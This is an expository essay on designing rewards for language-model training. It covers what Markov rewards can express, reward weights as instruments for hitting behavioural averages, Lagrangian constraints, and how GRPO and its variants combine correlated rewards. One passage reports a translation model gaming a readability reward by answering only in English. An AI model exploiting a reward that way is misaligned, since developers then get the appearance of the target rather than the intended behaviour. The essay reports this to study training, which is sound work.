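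People's preferences also limit the distances between rewards. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rearrange the closed formula to show that training changes the log-odds between two responses by the difference in their rewards divided by β. Suppose the reference model favours the worse of two answers by 20 to 1, and 73% of people prefer the better one, which corresponds to a reward difference of one point. With β at 1, the trained model still favours the worse answer by about 7 to 1. The developer can fix this by reducing β below about 0.33 or scaling up the reward, but either change also strengthens every other preference in the reward.

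Some preferences fit no set of scores. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives the example of a cycle, in which two thirds of people prefer answer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This can happen even if each person is consistent, for example when three equal groups rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB. To match these preferences, a reward model would have to score each answer 0.69 points above the next all the way round the cycle, which is impossible because the three differences must add up to zero. Its best fit is to score all three equally. The cycle limits how well a reward can describe people's preferences, but not which model a reward can produce. A developer who had decided how often the model should give each answer could still write scores that lead to those frequencies.

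### Goals that a reward cannot express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied which tasks a reward can express when its designer can choose it freely. They considered an agent that moves between states by choosing actions, and Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step. A task could be a set of acceptable behaviours, a ranking of behaviours or a ranking of sequences of events. They proved that each of these three kinds includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

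One example is the task of always moving in the same direction through a grid, whichever direction that is. Another has two states and two actions, and the agent should take each action in exactly one state. Suppose the states are two rooms the agent passes through, and the actions are turning left and turning right. The acceptable behaviours are left–right and right–left. Together they earn the same total reward as left–left and right–right, because each pair includes every turn in every room once. The two acceptable behaviours therefore can't both score higher than the two unacceptable ones.

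The result is less restrictive if acceptable behaviours can have different scores. Suppose only right–right is unacceptable. A point for each left turn gives left–left two points, the two mixed behaviours one point each and right–right none, so all three acceptable behaviours score higher than right–right. If the three had to score equally, right–right would have to get the same score. Abel and colleagues tested random sets of acceptable behaviours in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, rewards could express some but not all of the sets, and they could express more when acceptable behaviours were allowed to differ in score. The researchers also gave an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

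Language-model training avoids part of this problem because developers usually score a whole response. Such a score can express "British or American spelling, but not a mixture", which scoring each word on its own can't. The problem remains across separate conversations, since the score of one response doesn't depend on the others. A developer can still get a consistent model by rewarding British spelling everywhere, but can't write a reward that ranks both consistent models above every inconsistent one. Exact targets don't require such a ranking, because the developer needs only one model that meets them.

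A developer can also base a score on more than one response. To grade sycophancy, Gaebler and colleagues had a grader compare a response with new responses to a version of the prompt that omitted the user's opinion.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identified exactly which preferences a Markov reward can represent. Under their assumptions, the preferences must satisfy five conditions. Four come from the theory of expected utility:

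- For any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- The preferences contain no cycles.
- Mixing two options with the same third option doesn't reverse their order.
- If one option ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it.

The fifth condition applies when the same experience is added to the start of each of two sequences of events. This must multiply the strength of the preference between the sequences by a factor that depends only on the added experience. The two-room example violates this condition because the first turn determines which second turn is better.

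Bowling and colleagues found that a goal with a minimum requirement can violate the third condition. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful model that is at least 80% accurate. Model A has 85% accuracy and a helpfulness of 5, and model B has 75% accuracy and a helpfulness of 8, so the developer prefers A. Now suppose half of all questions go to a third model with 95% accuracy and a helpfulness of 5, and the other half go to either A or B. The combination with A has 90% accuracy and a helpfulness of 5, and the combination with B has 85% accuracy and a helpfulness of 6.5. Both meet the minimum, so the developer now prefers the combination with B.

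No single reward can reproduce that whole ranking, but finding the best model is easier. With a KL penalty, the best model that meets an attainable floor is also the best for some weighted sum of helpfulness and accuracy. The floor determines the weight, much as the length budget does in *LACONIC*.

### The dispute over scalar reward

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) made the most prominent argument about single-number rewards. They proposed that intelligence in general, including abilities such as perception, language and social intelligence, arises because it helps an agent to maximise reward. A squirrel that minimises hunger, for example, has to recognise nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead rivals. They distinguished this from the much weaker claim that "any behaviour can be encoded by maximisation of a reward signal" chosen for that purpose. Only the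 weaker claim matters for counting instruments, and the inverted formula supports it for language models.

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied that agents need several rewards kept separate, because a weighted sum can't select every reasonable compromise. Suppose three answers score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on politeness and brevity. The first or last answer has the highest total whatever the weights, so the balanced answer is never selected.

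This limit applies to weighted sums, but not to every single-number reward. If the developer rewards each answer by the lower of its two scores, the balanced answer gets 4 and the others get 0. If only the averages matter, the developer doesn't need the balanced answer, because giving each of the extreme answers half the time gives average scores of (5, 5).

Vamplew and colleagues also mention strict priorities, such as putting safety before helpfulness however small the difference in safety. No single number can represent this ordering when both qualities vary continuously. If there are finitely many possible responses, a large enough weight on safety has the same effect.

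*Reward Is Not Enough*, a forum post responding to Silver and colleagues, raises a different problem about learning. A young bird should find good singing rewarding so that it improves, but it should also find practice more rewarding the worse it sings. According to the post, bird brains solve this by sending different signals to the part that controls the song and the part that decides when to practise. A single reward might therefore be a poor way to teach a behaviour, even if that behaviour is the one that maximises it.

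Later work has mostly studied which goals particular kinds of reward can express. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that single-number Markov rewards can't express most tasks with several objectives, most tasks that depend on risk, or most "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proved that rewards made of several numbers can always single out a chosen set of deterministic behaviours. Bowling and colleagues reply that this extra power requires violating at least one of their conditions.

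Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare a reward to an expression in a language. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they express the same preferences. They also describe newer methods that can express goals such as keeping a total within a given range. Their comparison needs one adjustment for language models trained with a KL penalty, because doubling a reward with β fixed produces a different model even though the reward still expresses the same preferences.

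Vamplew and colleagues' practical objection still holds. They argue that even if a suitable single reward exists, people will usually find it easier to specify several rewards than to design one that captures everything. Separate rewards also make it easier to see which compromise an agent has made, and to change it when priorities change. The inverted formula doesn't remove the difficulty of designing a single reward, because a developer has to know the desired probability of every response before using it.

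## Reward weights and behavioural averages: where the count holds exactly

Developers rarely know how probable every response should be, but they often know a few averages they want, such as 60% polite answers and 50% correct ones. Many different models have those averages. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) proposed choosing the one closest to the reference model. This solution needs one number for each average, which is the same count as in Tinbergen's rule, although the paper came from work on reducing bias in generated text rather than from economics.

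### The closest model with the right averages

Let f₁, …, fₙ be features, the rules that score each response for a measured outcome, and let tᵢ be the target for the average of fᵢ. Among all the models that meet these targets, the developer wants the one with the smallest divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref). If any model meets the targets, there is exactly one closest model, and it has the form

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(λ₁f₁(y) + … + λₙfₙ(y)) / Z

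or is the limit of models of this form. Khalifa and colleagues took the theorem from the information theorists Imre Csiszár and Paul Shields.

The proof is short. Let π be a model of this form that meets the targets, and let c be any other model that meets them. The logarithm of π(y)/π_ref(y) is λ₁f₁(y) + … + λₙfₙ(y) − log Z. Its average over the responses of c depends only on the averages of the features, and these are the same for c and π. It follows that

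KL(c ‖ π_ref) = KL(c ‖ π) + KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term on the right is positive unless c equals π, so every other model that meets the targets is further from the reference model than π is.

This closest model is also the ideal result of training with a KL penalty when the features are the reward components and the reward weights are wⱼ = βλⱼ. With β fixed, n reward weights can therefore hit n target averages.

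### The effect matrix as a covariance

For a single prompt, raising the weight wⱼ slightly changes the logarithm of each response's probability at a rate of (fⱼ(y) − average of fⱼ)/β. Responses with more of feature j than average become more probable, and those with less become less probable. Multiplying this rate by fᵢ(y) and averaging over the model's responses gives

change in the average of fᵢ per unit of wⱼ = Cov(fᵢ, fⱼ) / β.

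The covariance of two features is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. With many prompts, it has to be calculated within each prompt and then averaged over prompts. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, derived the matrix of these covariances as the curvature of a function they minimise to find the weights. This matrix is also the effect matrix of Tinbergen's rule.

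Calculating one covariance across all prompts would give the wrong answer. Suppose that 80% of answers to easy questions are polite and 80% are correct, while for hard questions both figures are 20%. Suppose also that politeness and correctness are unrelated among answers to the same question. If half the questions are easy, the covariance across all answers is 0.09, because answers to easy questions are more often polite and more often correct. But the covariance within each question is zero, so a higher weight on politeness would leave correctness unchanged, since training can't make the questions easier.

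Huang and colleagues proved that the matrix has full rank unless some combination of the features is constant within every prompt. This exception would apply if a developer put one weight on the length of the response and another on the length of the whole conversation, including the prompt. The difference between these lengths varies across prompts but is constant within each one, so the two weights act as a single instrument. If features are nearly duplicates, the matrix still has full rank, but controlling them separately can take very large weights.

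This effect matrix has the same rank at every starting point with finite weights, which isn't true of nonlinear effect matrices in general. Changing the weights never reduces a probability to zero, so a combination of features that varied among the responses to some prompt still varies. If the features are independent, at most one set of weights can therefore hit any given set of targets.

The covariance form also settles the assignment problem when each team controls the weight on its own feature. Raising a weight never lowers the average of its own feature, and any two weights have equal effects on each other's features. If the teams take turns and each corrects its own average exactly, they are minimising the same convex function one weight at a time. If the features are also independent and finite weights can reach the targets, the teams converge on the weights that meet every target,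 however many teams there are.

These guarantees hold only if the reward components are the features the developer measures. If a reward model scores politeness during training but people score it afterwards, the effect of the politeness weight on people's scores is the covariance between the two scores, divided by β. The matrix is then no longer symmetric, and the developer has to check its rank separately.

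### Politeness and correctness with one weight and with two

Suppose that 40% of the reference model's answers to a prompt are polite and correct, 10% are only polite, 10% are only correct and 40% are neither. In total, 50% are polite and 50% are correct. The developer wants to raise politeness to 60% and keep correctness at exactly 50%.

With β at 1, the effect of each weight on its own average is 0.25, the variance of a feature that is 1 half the time. Its effect on the other average is the covariance of the two features, 0.40 − 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.15. Raising the politeness weight therefore raises correctness by 0.6 points for every point it adds to politeness.

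| | Reference model | One weight: 0.405 on politeness | Two weights: 0.624 on politeness, −0.367 on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite and correct | 40% | 48% | 44.1% |
| Only polite | 10% | 12% | 15.9% |
| Only correct | 10% | 8% | 5.9% |
| Neither | 40% | 32% | 34.1% |
| All polite answers | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| All correct answers | 50% | 56% | 50% |
| KL divergence from the reference | 0 | 0.020 | 0.031 |

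With one weight, the developer gets 60% polite answers but 56% correct ones. Adding a second weight that penalises correctness lowers the share of correct answers to the target of 50%. Meeting this added target also increases the new model's KL divergence from the reference model by about half.

The effect matrix alone gives nearly the right weights. Solving 0.25z₁ + 0.15z₂ = 0.1 and 0.15z₁ + 0.25z₂ = 0 gives 0.625 and −0.375, which produce 59.9% polite and 49.8% correct answers. The linear calculation is much less accurate for larger changes. For targets of 90% polite and 50% correct answers, it gives weights of 2.5 and −1.5, which produce only 84.5% and 40.7%. The exact weights are 2.86 and −1.19. Two weights are still enough, but the developer has to recalculate the effect matrix as the weights change.

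### Solving for the weights

A developer can calculate the weights before training. Khalifa and colleagues drew a large sample of texts from the reference model and gave each text an importance of exp(λ₁f₁ + … + λₙfₙ). The importance-weighted averages of the features estimate the averages that any choice of λ would produce. Gradient descent then adjusts λ in small steps to bring these estimates close to the targets.

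In *disco*, a software toolkit for this method, Kruszewski, Rozen and Dymetman (2023) raise each weight in proportion to how far its average is below the target, or lower it if the average is above. They also give a version that averages over prompts. In the politeness example with a step size of 2, the first step raises the politeness weight from 0 to 0.2 and leaves the correctness weight at 0, because correctness is still on target. The averages become 55% polite and 53% correct. The next step raises the politeness weight again and lowers the correctness weight below zero. Further steps bring the weights to 0.624 and −0.367.

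These estimates are reliable only if the sample is large enough. Huang and colleagues used up to 1,000 prompts and 128 responses to each. Their calculated weight stabilised at around 600 prompts, but it was too high when they had fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially when they asked for a large change. Khalifa and colleagues stopped their search once the squared distance from the targets was below 0.01. For a single target, that allows an error of almost ten percentage points before training begins.

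### Averages that no weights can reach

Even with a full-rank effect matrix, reward weights can't produce every set of averages. For a single prompt, each response is a point whose coordinates are its feature values, and a model's averages are the average of these points, weighted by the probability of each response. If each answer is either polite or not, and either correct or not, the points are the four corners of a square. Because all four kinds of answer are possible, two finite reward weights can produce any pair of percentages strictly between 0% and 100%.

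The region of achievable targets is smaller when two qualities never occur together. No answer is both entirely in French and entirely in English, so the shares of French and English answers can't add up to more than 100%. A target of 60% French and 50% English is therefore impossible, even though the two features are independent and the effect matrix has rank 2. If a developer kept adjusting each weight by the shortfall in its share, both weights would rise forever, while the model would settle at about 55% French and 45% English.

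Targets of 60% French and 40% English lie on the edge of the region because they add up to 100%, which leaves no answers in other languages. Suppose the reference model answers in French 20% of the time, in English 50% and in other languages 30%, with β at 1. Weights of 4.5 on French and 3.2 on English reduce the other languages to about 1% of answers, and weights of 6.8 and 5.5 reduce them to about 0.1%. Each further tenfold reduction requires adding 2.3 to both weights, so no finite weights reach the targets exactly.

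Requiring a feature in every response is another target on the edge. When all the targets are like this, Khalifa and colleagues set the probability of any response that lacks a required feature to zero and rescale the other probabilities. Khalifa and colleagues approximate this with large finite weights when only some of the targets are like this.

### Floors and ceilings

The developer in the politeness example would probably be happy with 56% correct answers, and could make 50% a floor instead of an exact target. In constrained training, the developer maximises a reward minus the KL penalty while keeping some averages at or above their floors. The same method handles ceilings, because a ceiling on a feature's average is equivalent to a floor on the average of its negative.

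The standard method multiplies each limited feature by a number called a Lagrange multiplier and adds the result to the reward. This multiplier is a reward weight that the calculation determines, and for a floor it can't be negative. For the best model, either the feature's average is exactly at the floor or the multiplier is zero.

If the developer wants 60% polite answers and at least 50% correct ones, the weight of 0.405 is the only instrument needed. Correctness rises to 56%, which is above the floor, so the floor's multiplier is zero. The negative weight would be needed only if the target for correctness were exactly 50%.

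Suppose instead that correct answers tend to be curt, so that 10% of the reference model's answers are polite and correct, 40% are only polite, 40% are only correct and 10% are neither. The weight of 0.405 again gives 60% polite answers, but correctness falls to 44%. The floor is now binding, so the developer needs two weights, 0.624 on politeness and 0.367 (the floor's multiplier) on correctness.

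Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) call the multiplier a "shadow price" in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. In this example, raising the floor from 50% to 51% would increase the divergence from the reference model by about 0.004, roughly the multiplier times one percentage point.

Latham and Moharrami (2026) prove in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* that with one floor, the multiplier is zero whenever the best model without the floor already satisfies it. With several floors, the developer has to find all the multipliers together, because a weight that enforces one floor may push another average below its own. If the features are independent, the developer needs one instrument for each exact target and each binding limit, but usually has to solve the problem to learn which limits are binding.

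A single multiplier is easy to find. Chittepu and colleagues show that raising the weight on a penalty never raises the average of the penalised quantity, so a developer can find the right weight by repeatedly halving the range it must lie in. This search does not extend directly to several multipliers, but the function to minimise is still convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Latham and Moharrami also show that the multipliers stay finite if some model exceeds every floor.

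Preferences determine a learned score only up to a constant for each prompt. These constants change the average score, so the meaning of a floor such as −0.65 depends on them. Huang and colleagues avoid this by setting each floor as an improvement over the reference model, which the constants don't affect.

Latham and Moharrami tested the calculation on a data set with two candidate responses to each prompt. They maximised a safety score, with a floor on average helpfulness set at 70% of the possible improvement. Because there were only two candidates, they could calculate the new probabilities directly instead of training a network. Average helpfulness rose from −0.887 to −0.648, within 0.001 of the floor. The same multiplier gave −0.629 on a separate set of test prompts, which was above the floor rather than on it, so the right weight depends on the prompts as well as the model.

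### From calculated weights to a trained model

The theorem describes the best possible model, but a developer still has to train a network to approximate it. Khalifa and colleagues did this in 2020 with a version of GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia biographies. At the start, only 7.4% of the biographies it generated were about women. Training it towards a target of 50% raised the share to about 36%. They then set targets for four professions at once.

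| Share of biographies | Before training | Target | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 2% | 40% | 20% |
| Art | 10% | 40% | 32% |
| Business | 11% | 10% | 10% |
| Sports | 20% | 10% | 12% |

All four shares moved in the right direction or stayed close to their targets, but the science share moved only about halfway to its target. The targets add up to 100%, so if no biography could count towards two professions, they would lie on the edge of the attainable region, and no finite weights would reach them exactly.

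A harder experiment, in which every biography had to be about a scientist and half had to be about women, gives better evidence of the shortfall's source. In *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021) started from the network that Khalifa and colleagues had trained for this task. Of the biographies it produced, 69.0% were about scientists and 27.3% were about women. Eikema and colleagues then compared the network's probability for each biography with the probability implied by the calculated weights, and discarded many of the biographies that the network produced too often. The shares rose to 99.7% scientists and 44.8% women when they kept one biography in ten, and to 99.8% and 49.5% when they kept one in a thousand. The calculated weights were therefore nearly right, and most of the error came from training.

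Kruszewski and colleagues found a similar shortfall in a small chatbot, BlenderBot. They wanted it to average 0.8 on each of four personality traits. Training raised its score for extraverted from 0.59 to 0.64, observant from 0.42 to 0.56, feeling from 0.55 to 0.69, and prospecting from 0.48 to 0.56. That closed between about a quarter and a little over half of each gap. This result is harder to interpret because they did not report whether the chatbot could reach all four targets at once.

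The calculation predicted the outcome much better in an experiment by Huang and colleagues. They used Alpaca-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and set a minimum average safety score. For each of eight minimums, they calculated the multiplier from sampled responses, predicted how much safety would improve, and then trained the model once with that multiplier. The measured improvements were close to the predictions, and the models nearly met the minimums. This is good evidence that a calculated weight can work in real training with one constraint. Huang and colleagues left experiments with several constraints until suitable data became available.

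Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) object in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* that this one-shot approach calculates the multiplier for a best model that a neural network may not be able to reach. The alternative is to adjust the multiplier during training, using the averages the model actually produces, much as *LACONIC* does for length. These primal-dual methods can correct for a shortfall in training, but they can also overshoot repeatedly.

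Li and colleagues illustrate this with two possible answers. The first earns a reward of 1 and the second earns nothing, but the model may give the first at most 30% of the time. The reference model already gives it 30% of the time, so the reference model is the best model. The right multiplier is 1, which makes the two answers equally rewarding, but the standard method never settled at that value in their simulation. The method adjusts the multiplier to the model's current behaviour and the model to the current multiplier, so each correction can come too late.

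Their remedy, called optimistic updating, bases each change on a prediction of the next correction. They double the latest measured gradient for the multiplier and subtract the previous one. They prove that this converges to the exact optimum if training can set every probability freely. For a neural network, they prove only that it gets within some distance of the optimum, and that distance depends on the errors in training.

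They also tested the method on the same Alpaca model with one safety constraint, deliberately using large steps that made the standard method unstable. The optimistic version ended with higher scores for both helpfulness and safety. This is evidence that it is stable under those settings, but not that it would beat a well-tuned standard method or could hit several targets at once.

Chittepu and colleagues avoid training. They calculate the multiplier from sampled responses, then generate several answers to each new prompt and keep the one with the highest combined score. They regard the multiplier as exact for methods that sample whole responses, but only a heuristic for methods that apply the score token by token. To choose the next token with the right probability, a developer would have to account for every possible way of finishing the response.

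## Correlated rewards and the loss of independent instruments

A developer with one reward weight for each target has enough instruments only if the weights have independent effects. The same condition applies to governments, which usually want full employment and stable prices, and can manage total demand through fiscal policy (taxes and public spending) or monetary policy (chiefly interest rates). The American economist James Tobin (1990) argued in *On the theory of macroeconomic policy* that these two instruments are not enough to hit both targets, because for these targets they are "collinear". Apart from small and temporary effects on exchange rates, the two policies move employment and prices in the same proportion, so one can stand in for the other.

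Tobin added that the mix of the two policies does affect how national output is divided between investment and consumption. A government might therefore be able to hit targets for employment and investment with these two instruments, even though they can't hit targets for both employment and prices. Whether instruments are independent depends on the set of targets.

Because the exchange-rate effects are small, the two instruments are nearly dependent. The two columns of the effect matrix are almost but not exactly multiples of each other, so the matrix has rank 2 and a solution exists in theory. To reach it, the policymaker has to push the instruments hard in opposite directions, so that most of their effects cancel and a small difference remains.

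### When two qualities almost always occur together

Reward weights become nearly dependent when the qualities they reward almost always occur together. In the earlier example, 20% of the reference model's answers had only one of the two qualities. Weights of 0.62 on politeness and −0.37 on correctness raised politeness from 50% to 60% and kept correctness at 50%. Suppose instead that 49% of answers are polite and correct, 1% are only polite, 1% are only correct and 49% are neither. Half the answers are still polite and half are correct, but the same targets now require weights of 2.52 and −2.29.

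The table shows how the weights grow as answers with only one of the two qualities become rarer, with β at 1.

| Answers with only one quality | Correlation | Weight on politeness | Weight on correctness | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.020 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.62 | −0.37 | 0.031 |
| 2% | 0.96 | 2.52 | −2.29 | 0.158 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 5.52 | −5.30 | 0.44 |
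| None | 1 | No solution | No solution | – |

With a correlation of 0.96, a weight on politeness alone would raise correctness to 59.6%, almost as much as politeness. To separate the two, training has to raise the share of polite but wrong answers from 1% to 10%. The resulting KL divergence from the reference model is about five times what the same targets required when the correlation was 0.6.

The solution is also sensitive to estimation errors. Suppose the developer estimates from a sample that each of the two mixed kinds of answer makes up 1% of the total, when the true figure is 2%. The calculated weights then give 64% polite and 45% correct answers. An error of the same size in the earlier example would shift each result by less than one percentage point. The linear calculation from the effect matrix was nearly right before, but it now gives weights of 5.1 and −4.9, which would make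 82% of answers polite and only 22% correct.

Training algorithms have a further difficulty because they learn from small samples of the model's own responses. A group of four responses to this prompt has only a 4% chance of including one that is polite but wrong, compared with 34% in the earlier example. The developer wants to exploit the difference between the two rewards, but most groups contain no evidence of it.

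### How training algorithms combine rewards

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used algorithm for reinforcement learning. The model produces a group of responses to each prompt, and the algorithm scores them. It calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the response's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. When there are several rewards, developers usually normalise their weighted sum.

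Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the overall size of the weights, so k weights provide only k − 1 instruments. If there is a KL penalty, its coefficient β provides one more.

The loss can be greater in small groups. Suppose the model gives two responses, and each can earn one point for being polite and one for being correct. Whenever their totals differ, GRPO gives the better response an advantage of 0.71 and the worse one −0.71, however large the difference is. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) criticised GRPO in *GDPO* for discarding the size of the difference. Their method normalises each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. The table compares the two methods on this example but omits GDPO's final rescaling across the whole batch of prompts.

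| First response | Second response | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither quality | Polite only | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| Neither quality | Polite and correct | −0.71, 0.71 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| Polite only | Polite and correct | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| Polite only | Correct only | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the last row, the developer raises the weight on politeness from 1 to 1.1 and leaves correctness at 1. GDPO gives the polite response an advantage of 0.07, in proportion to the small difference in weights. GRPO gives it 0.71, the same as if the weight on politeness were 100. With GRPO in groups of two, any pair of positive weights that favours politeness produces the same training, so the developer can't use the weights to make fine adjustments. Larger groups restore some fine control, because the standard deviation then depends on several different totals.

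In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) had already proposed normalising rewards separately, for a different reason. They showed that under GRPO the reward that varies most tends to have the most influence. If two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. After separate normalisation, both correlations are 0.71.

Their clearest example is translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability score varied more. Under GRPO, the small model Llama-3.2-3B learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually answered only in English, which scored 0.99 for readability. A judge model chose its output over the original model's only 36% of the time, compared with 69% when the rewards were normalised separately. The developer had two instruments in both cases,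 and a much smaller weight on readability might also have prevented the failure. Separate normalisation mainly saves the developer from having to find that weight.

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on three kinds of task. In the first, models learned to call external software tools, with one reward for a correct call and one for the required format. Averaged over five runs, a model with 1.5 billion parameters made correct calls 32.8% of the time with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. It used the right format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. The gains were smaller for a model twice the size, at 1.7 percentage points for correct calls and 0.6 for format.

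The mathematics training rewarded correct answers and answers of at most 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics competition for school students, with the share of answers over the limit in brackets.

| Model | Before this training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
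| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GDPO did better on both measures for all three models, but every model still lost some accuracy as its answers became shorter.

Training on programming used three rewards, for passing tests, staying within the length limit and running without errors. On the CodeContests problems, both methods passed 65.6% of the tests. GDPO reduced the share of over-long answers from 19.3% to 15.8% and the share of programs with errors from 3.9% to 2.5%.

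It is less clear that these gains come from preserving finer distinctions between responses. Liu and colleagues also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, which gives the second response a different advantage in each of the table's first two rows, but the resulting model never used the required format in tool-calling tests. In that task, the score for correct calls ranged from −3 to 3 and the score for format only from 0 to 1, so format had little influence on the plain sum. Normalising each reward separately removes this imbalance. Some of GDPO's benefit may therefore come from changing the effective weights, which a developer could also do by hand.

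Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, found smaller differences between GDPO and GRPO when they trained four sizes of a programming model with seven rewards. GDPO's average pass rate was within 0.2 percentage points of GRPO's for the three smaller models and 1.6 points higher for the largest.

Positively correlated rewards have a larger standard deviation when added than uncorrelated ones, because the variance of a total is the sum of all the variances and covariances of its parts. In the politeness example, the standard deviation of the total is 0.71 if the two qualities are unrelated and 0.99 if their correlation is 0.96. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total, so correlation shrinks the advantages of every response in the group by the same factor and leaves the relative weights of the rewards unchanged.

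The proposed method, CorrGRPO, divides by a number that depends only on the correlations between the rewards, not on their scales. Its average pass rates were 0.8 to 4.2 points higher than GRPO's. The method changes how much each prompt contributes to training, but it doesn't make nearly dependent rewards more independent.

### When one reward is much easier to earn

A weight can also fail as an instrument because changing it has almost no effect. Liu and colleagues tried to make DeepSeek-R1-7B put correctness ahead of brevity. They held the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. On AIME, neither 0.75 nor 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers by more than 1.3 percentage points with either algorithm. The share clearly rose only at 0.25.

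They attribute this to a difference in difficulty. Any model can learn to stop before 4,000 tokens, and both algorithms brought the length reward close to its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell at first. A calculation suggests why changing the weight had so little effect. Suppose long answers to some problem are correct 60% of the time, short ones are correct 20% of the time, and the weight on length is w. Long answers score 0.6 on average and short ones score 0.2 + w. Short answers score higher whenever w is above 0.4, so weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.5 all favour short answers, and only 0.25 favours long ones. Both algorithms rescale the rewards, so the real threshold would be somewhat different.

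With a KL penalty, a weight's effect on its own feature is proportional to the feature's variance. For a yes-or-no feature, the variance falls from 0.25 when half of all responses have the feature to about 0.01 when 99% do. The weight's column in the effect matrix is then close to zero, so the developer has in practice lost an instrument, even though no other instrument has the same effects.

Liu and colleagues' remedy is a conditional reward, which gives the point for length only if the answer is also correct. In the calculation above, short answers would then earn 0.2 × (1 + w), which is at most 0.4 for the weights they tried, so long answers would earn more at every weight. On AIME, with GDPO and a length weight of 1, the conditional reward raised accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the 55.4% before training. The share of over-long answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the 85.6%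 before training. The weight also became more useful, because lowering it from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of over-long answers.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, automatically reduce the weight on an easy reward. They multiply each weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s measures, from 0 to 1, how close the average reward is to its maximum. With γ at 0.75, a reward at 96% of its maximum keeps only 9% of its weight. In one comparison, average accuracy on four mathematics tests was 49.9% with this rule and 42.6% with GDPO, but answers were longer (856 tokens against 487). The rule adds at most one instrument, the exponent γ, and raising it moved the model towards correctness and away from the length target. The developer can't set the adjusted weights directly, because they depend on the model's progress.

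### Removing the correlation

Conditional rewards make the weight on an easy reward effective, but they also make the rewards more correlated. Olaleye, Meribe and Adepoju (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, trained a small model to call tools and set every other reward to zero whenever accuracy was zero. With three rewards, the average correlation between format and length was 0.80, and each correlated with accuracy at about 0.64. The researchers traced most of this correlation to the shared condition.

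They tried to correct for it by whitening, a standard statistical technique that converts correlated scores into uncorrelated components, each as close as possible to one of the original scores. When a developer adds correlated scores without whitening, the total counts their shared variation more than once. In the experiment with two rewards, accuracy had a weight of 1, format had a weight of 0.5 and their average correlation was 0.645. The plain sum gives the corresponding uncorrelated components weights of 1.11 and 0.81, so format counts for nearly three quarters as much as accuracy instead of half.

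The angle between the intended and effective weights, treated as vectors, measures the discrepancy between them. It was 9.6 degrees with two rewards, 16.0 with three and 20.7 with four. These figures are for rewards normalised over the whole batch, so they don't apply exactly to GDPO, which normalises within each group.

Olaleye and colleagues acknowledge that this is a distortion only if the developer meant the weights to apply to the uncorrelated components. If a weight of 0.5 means that a point for format is worth half a point for accuracy, the weighted sum of the raw scores is already right. A developer with numerical targets doesn't need to choose between these readings, because the right weights are whichever ones hit the targets. Whitening also can't add an instrument, because every set of weights on the whitened scores is equivalent to some set of weights on the normalised originals,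 as long as the rewards are not perfectly correlated.

Whitening can even train a model against one of its rewards. Let a be the larger of two weights and b the smaller. Olaleye and colleagues proved that whitening gives the second reward a negative effective weight if the correlation exceeds

2ab / (a² + b²).

For weights of 1 and 0.5, the limit is 0.80. For weights of 1 and 0.3, it is only 0.55, and at a correlation of 0.98 the effective weights are 2.94 and −2.01. These are large and have opposite signs, like the weights that separated politeness from correctness. The developer needed a negative weight in that example to stop correctness from rising. Here the developer has asked for more of both qualities, but the method reverses the second request by giving that quality a negative weight.

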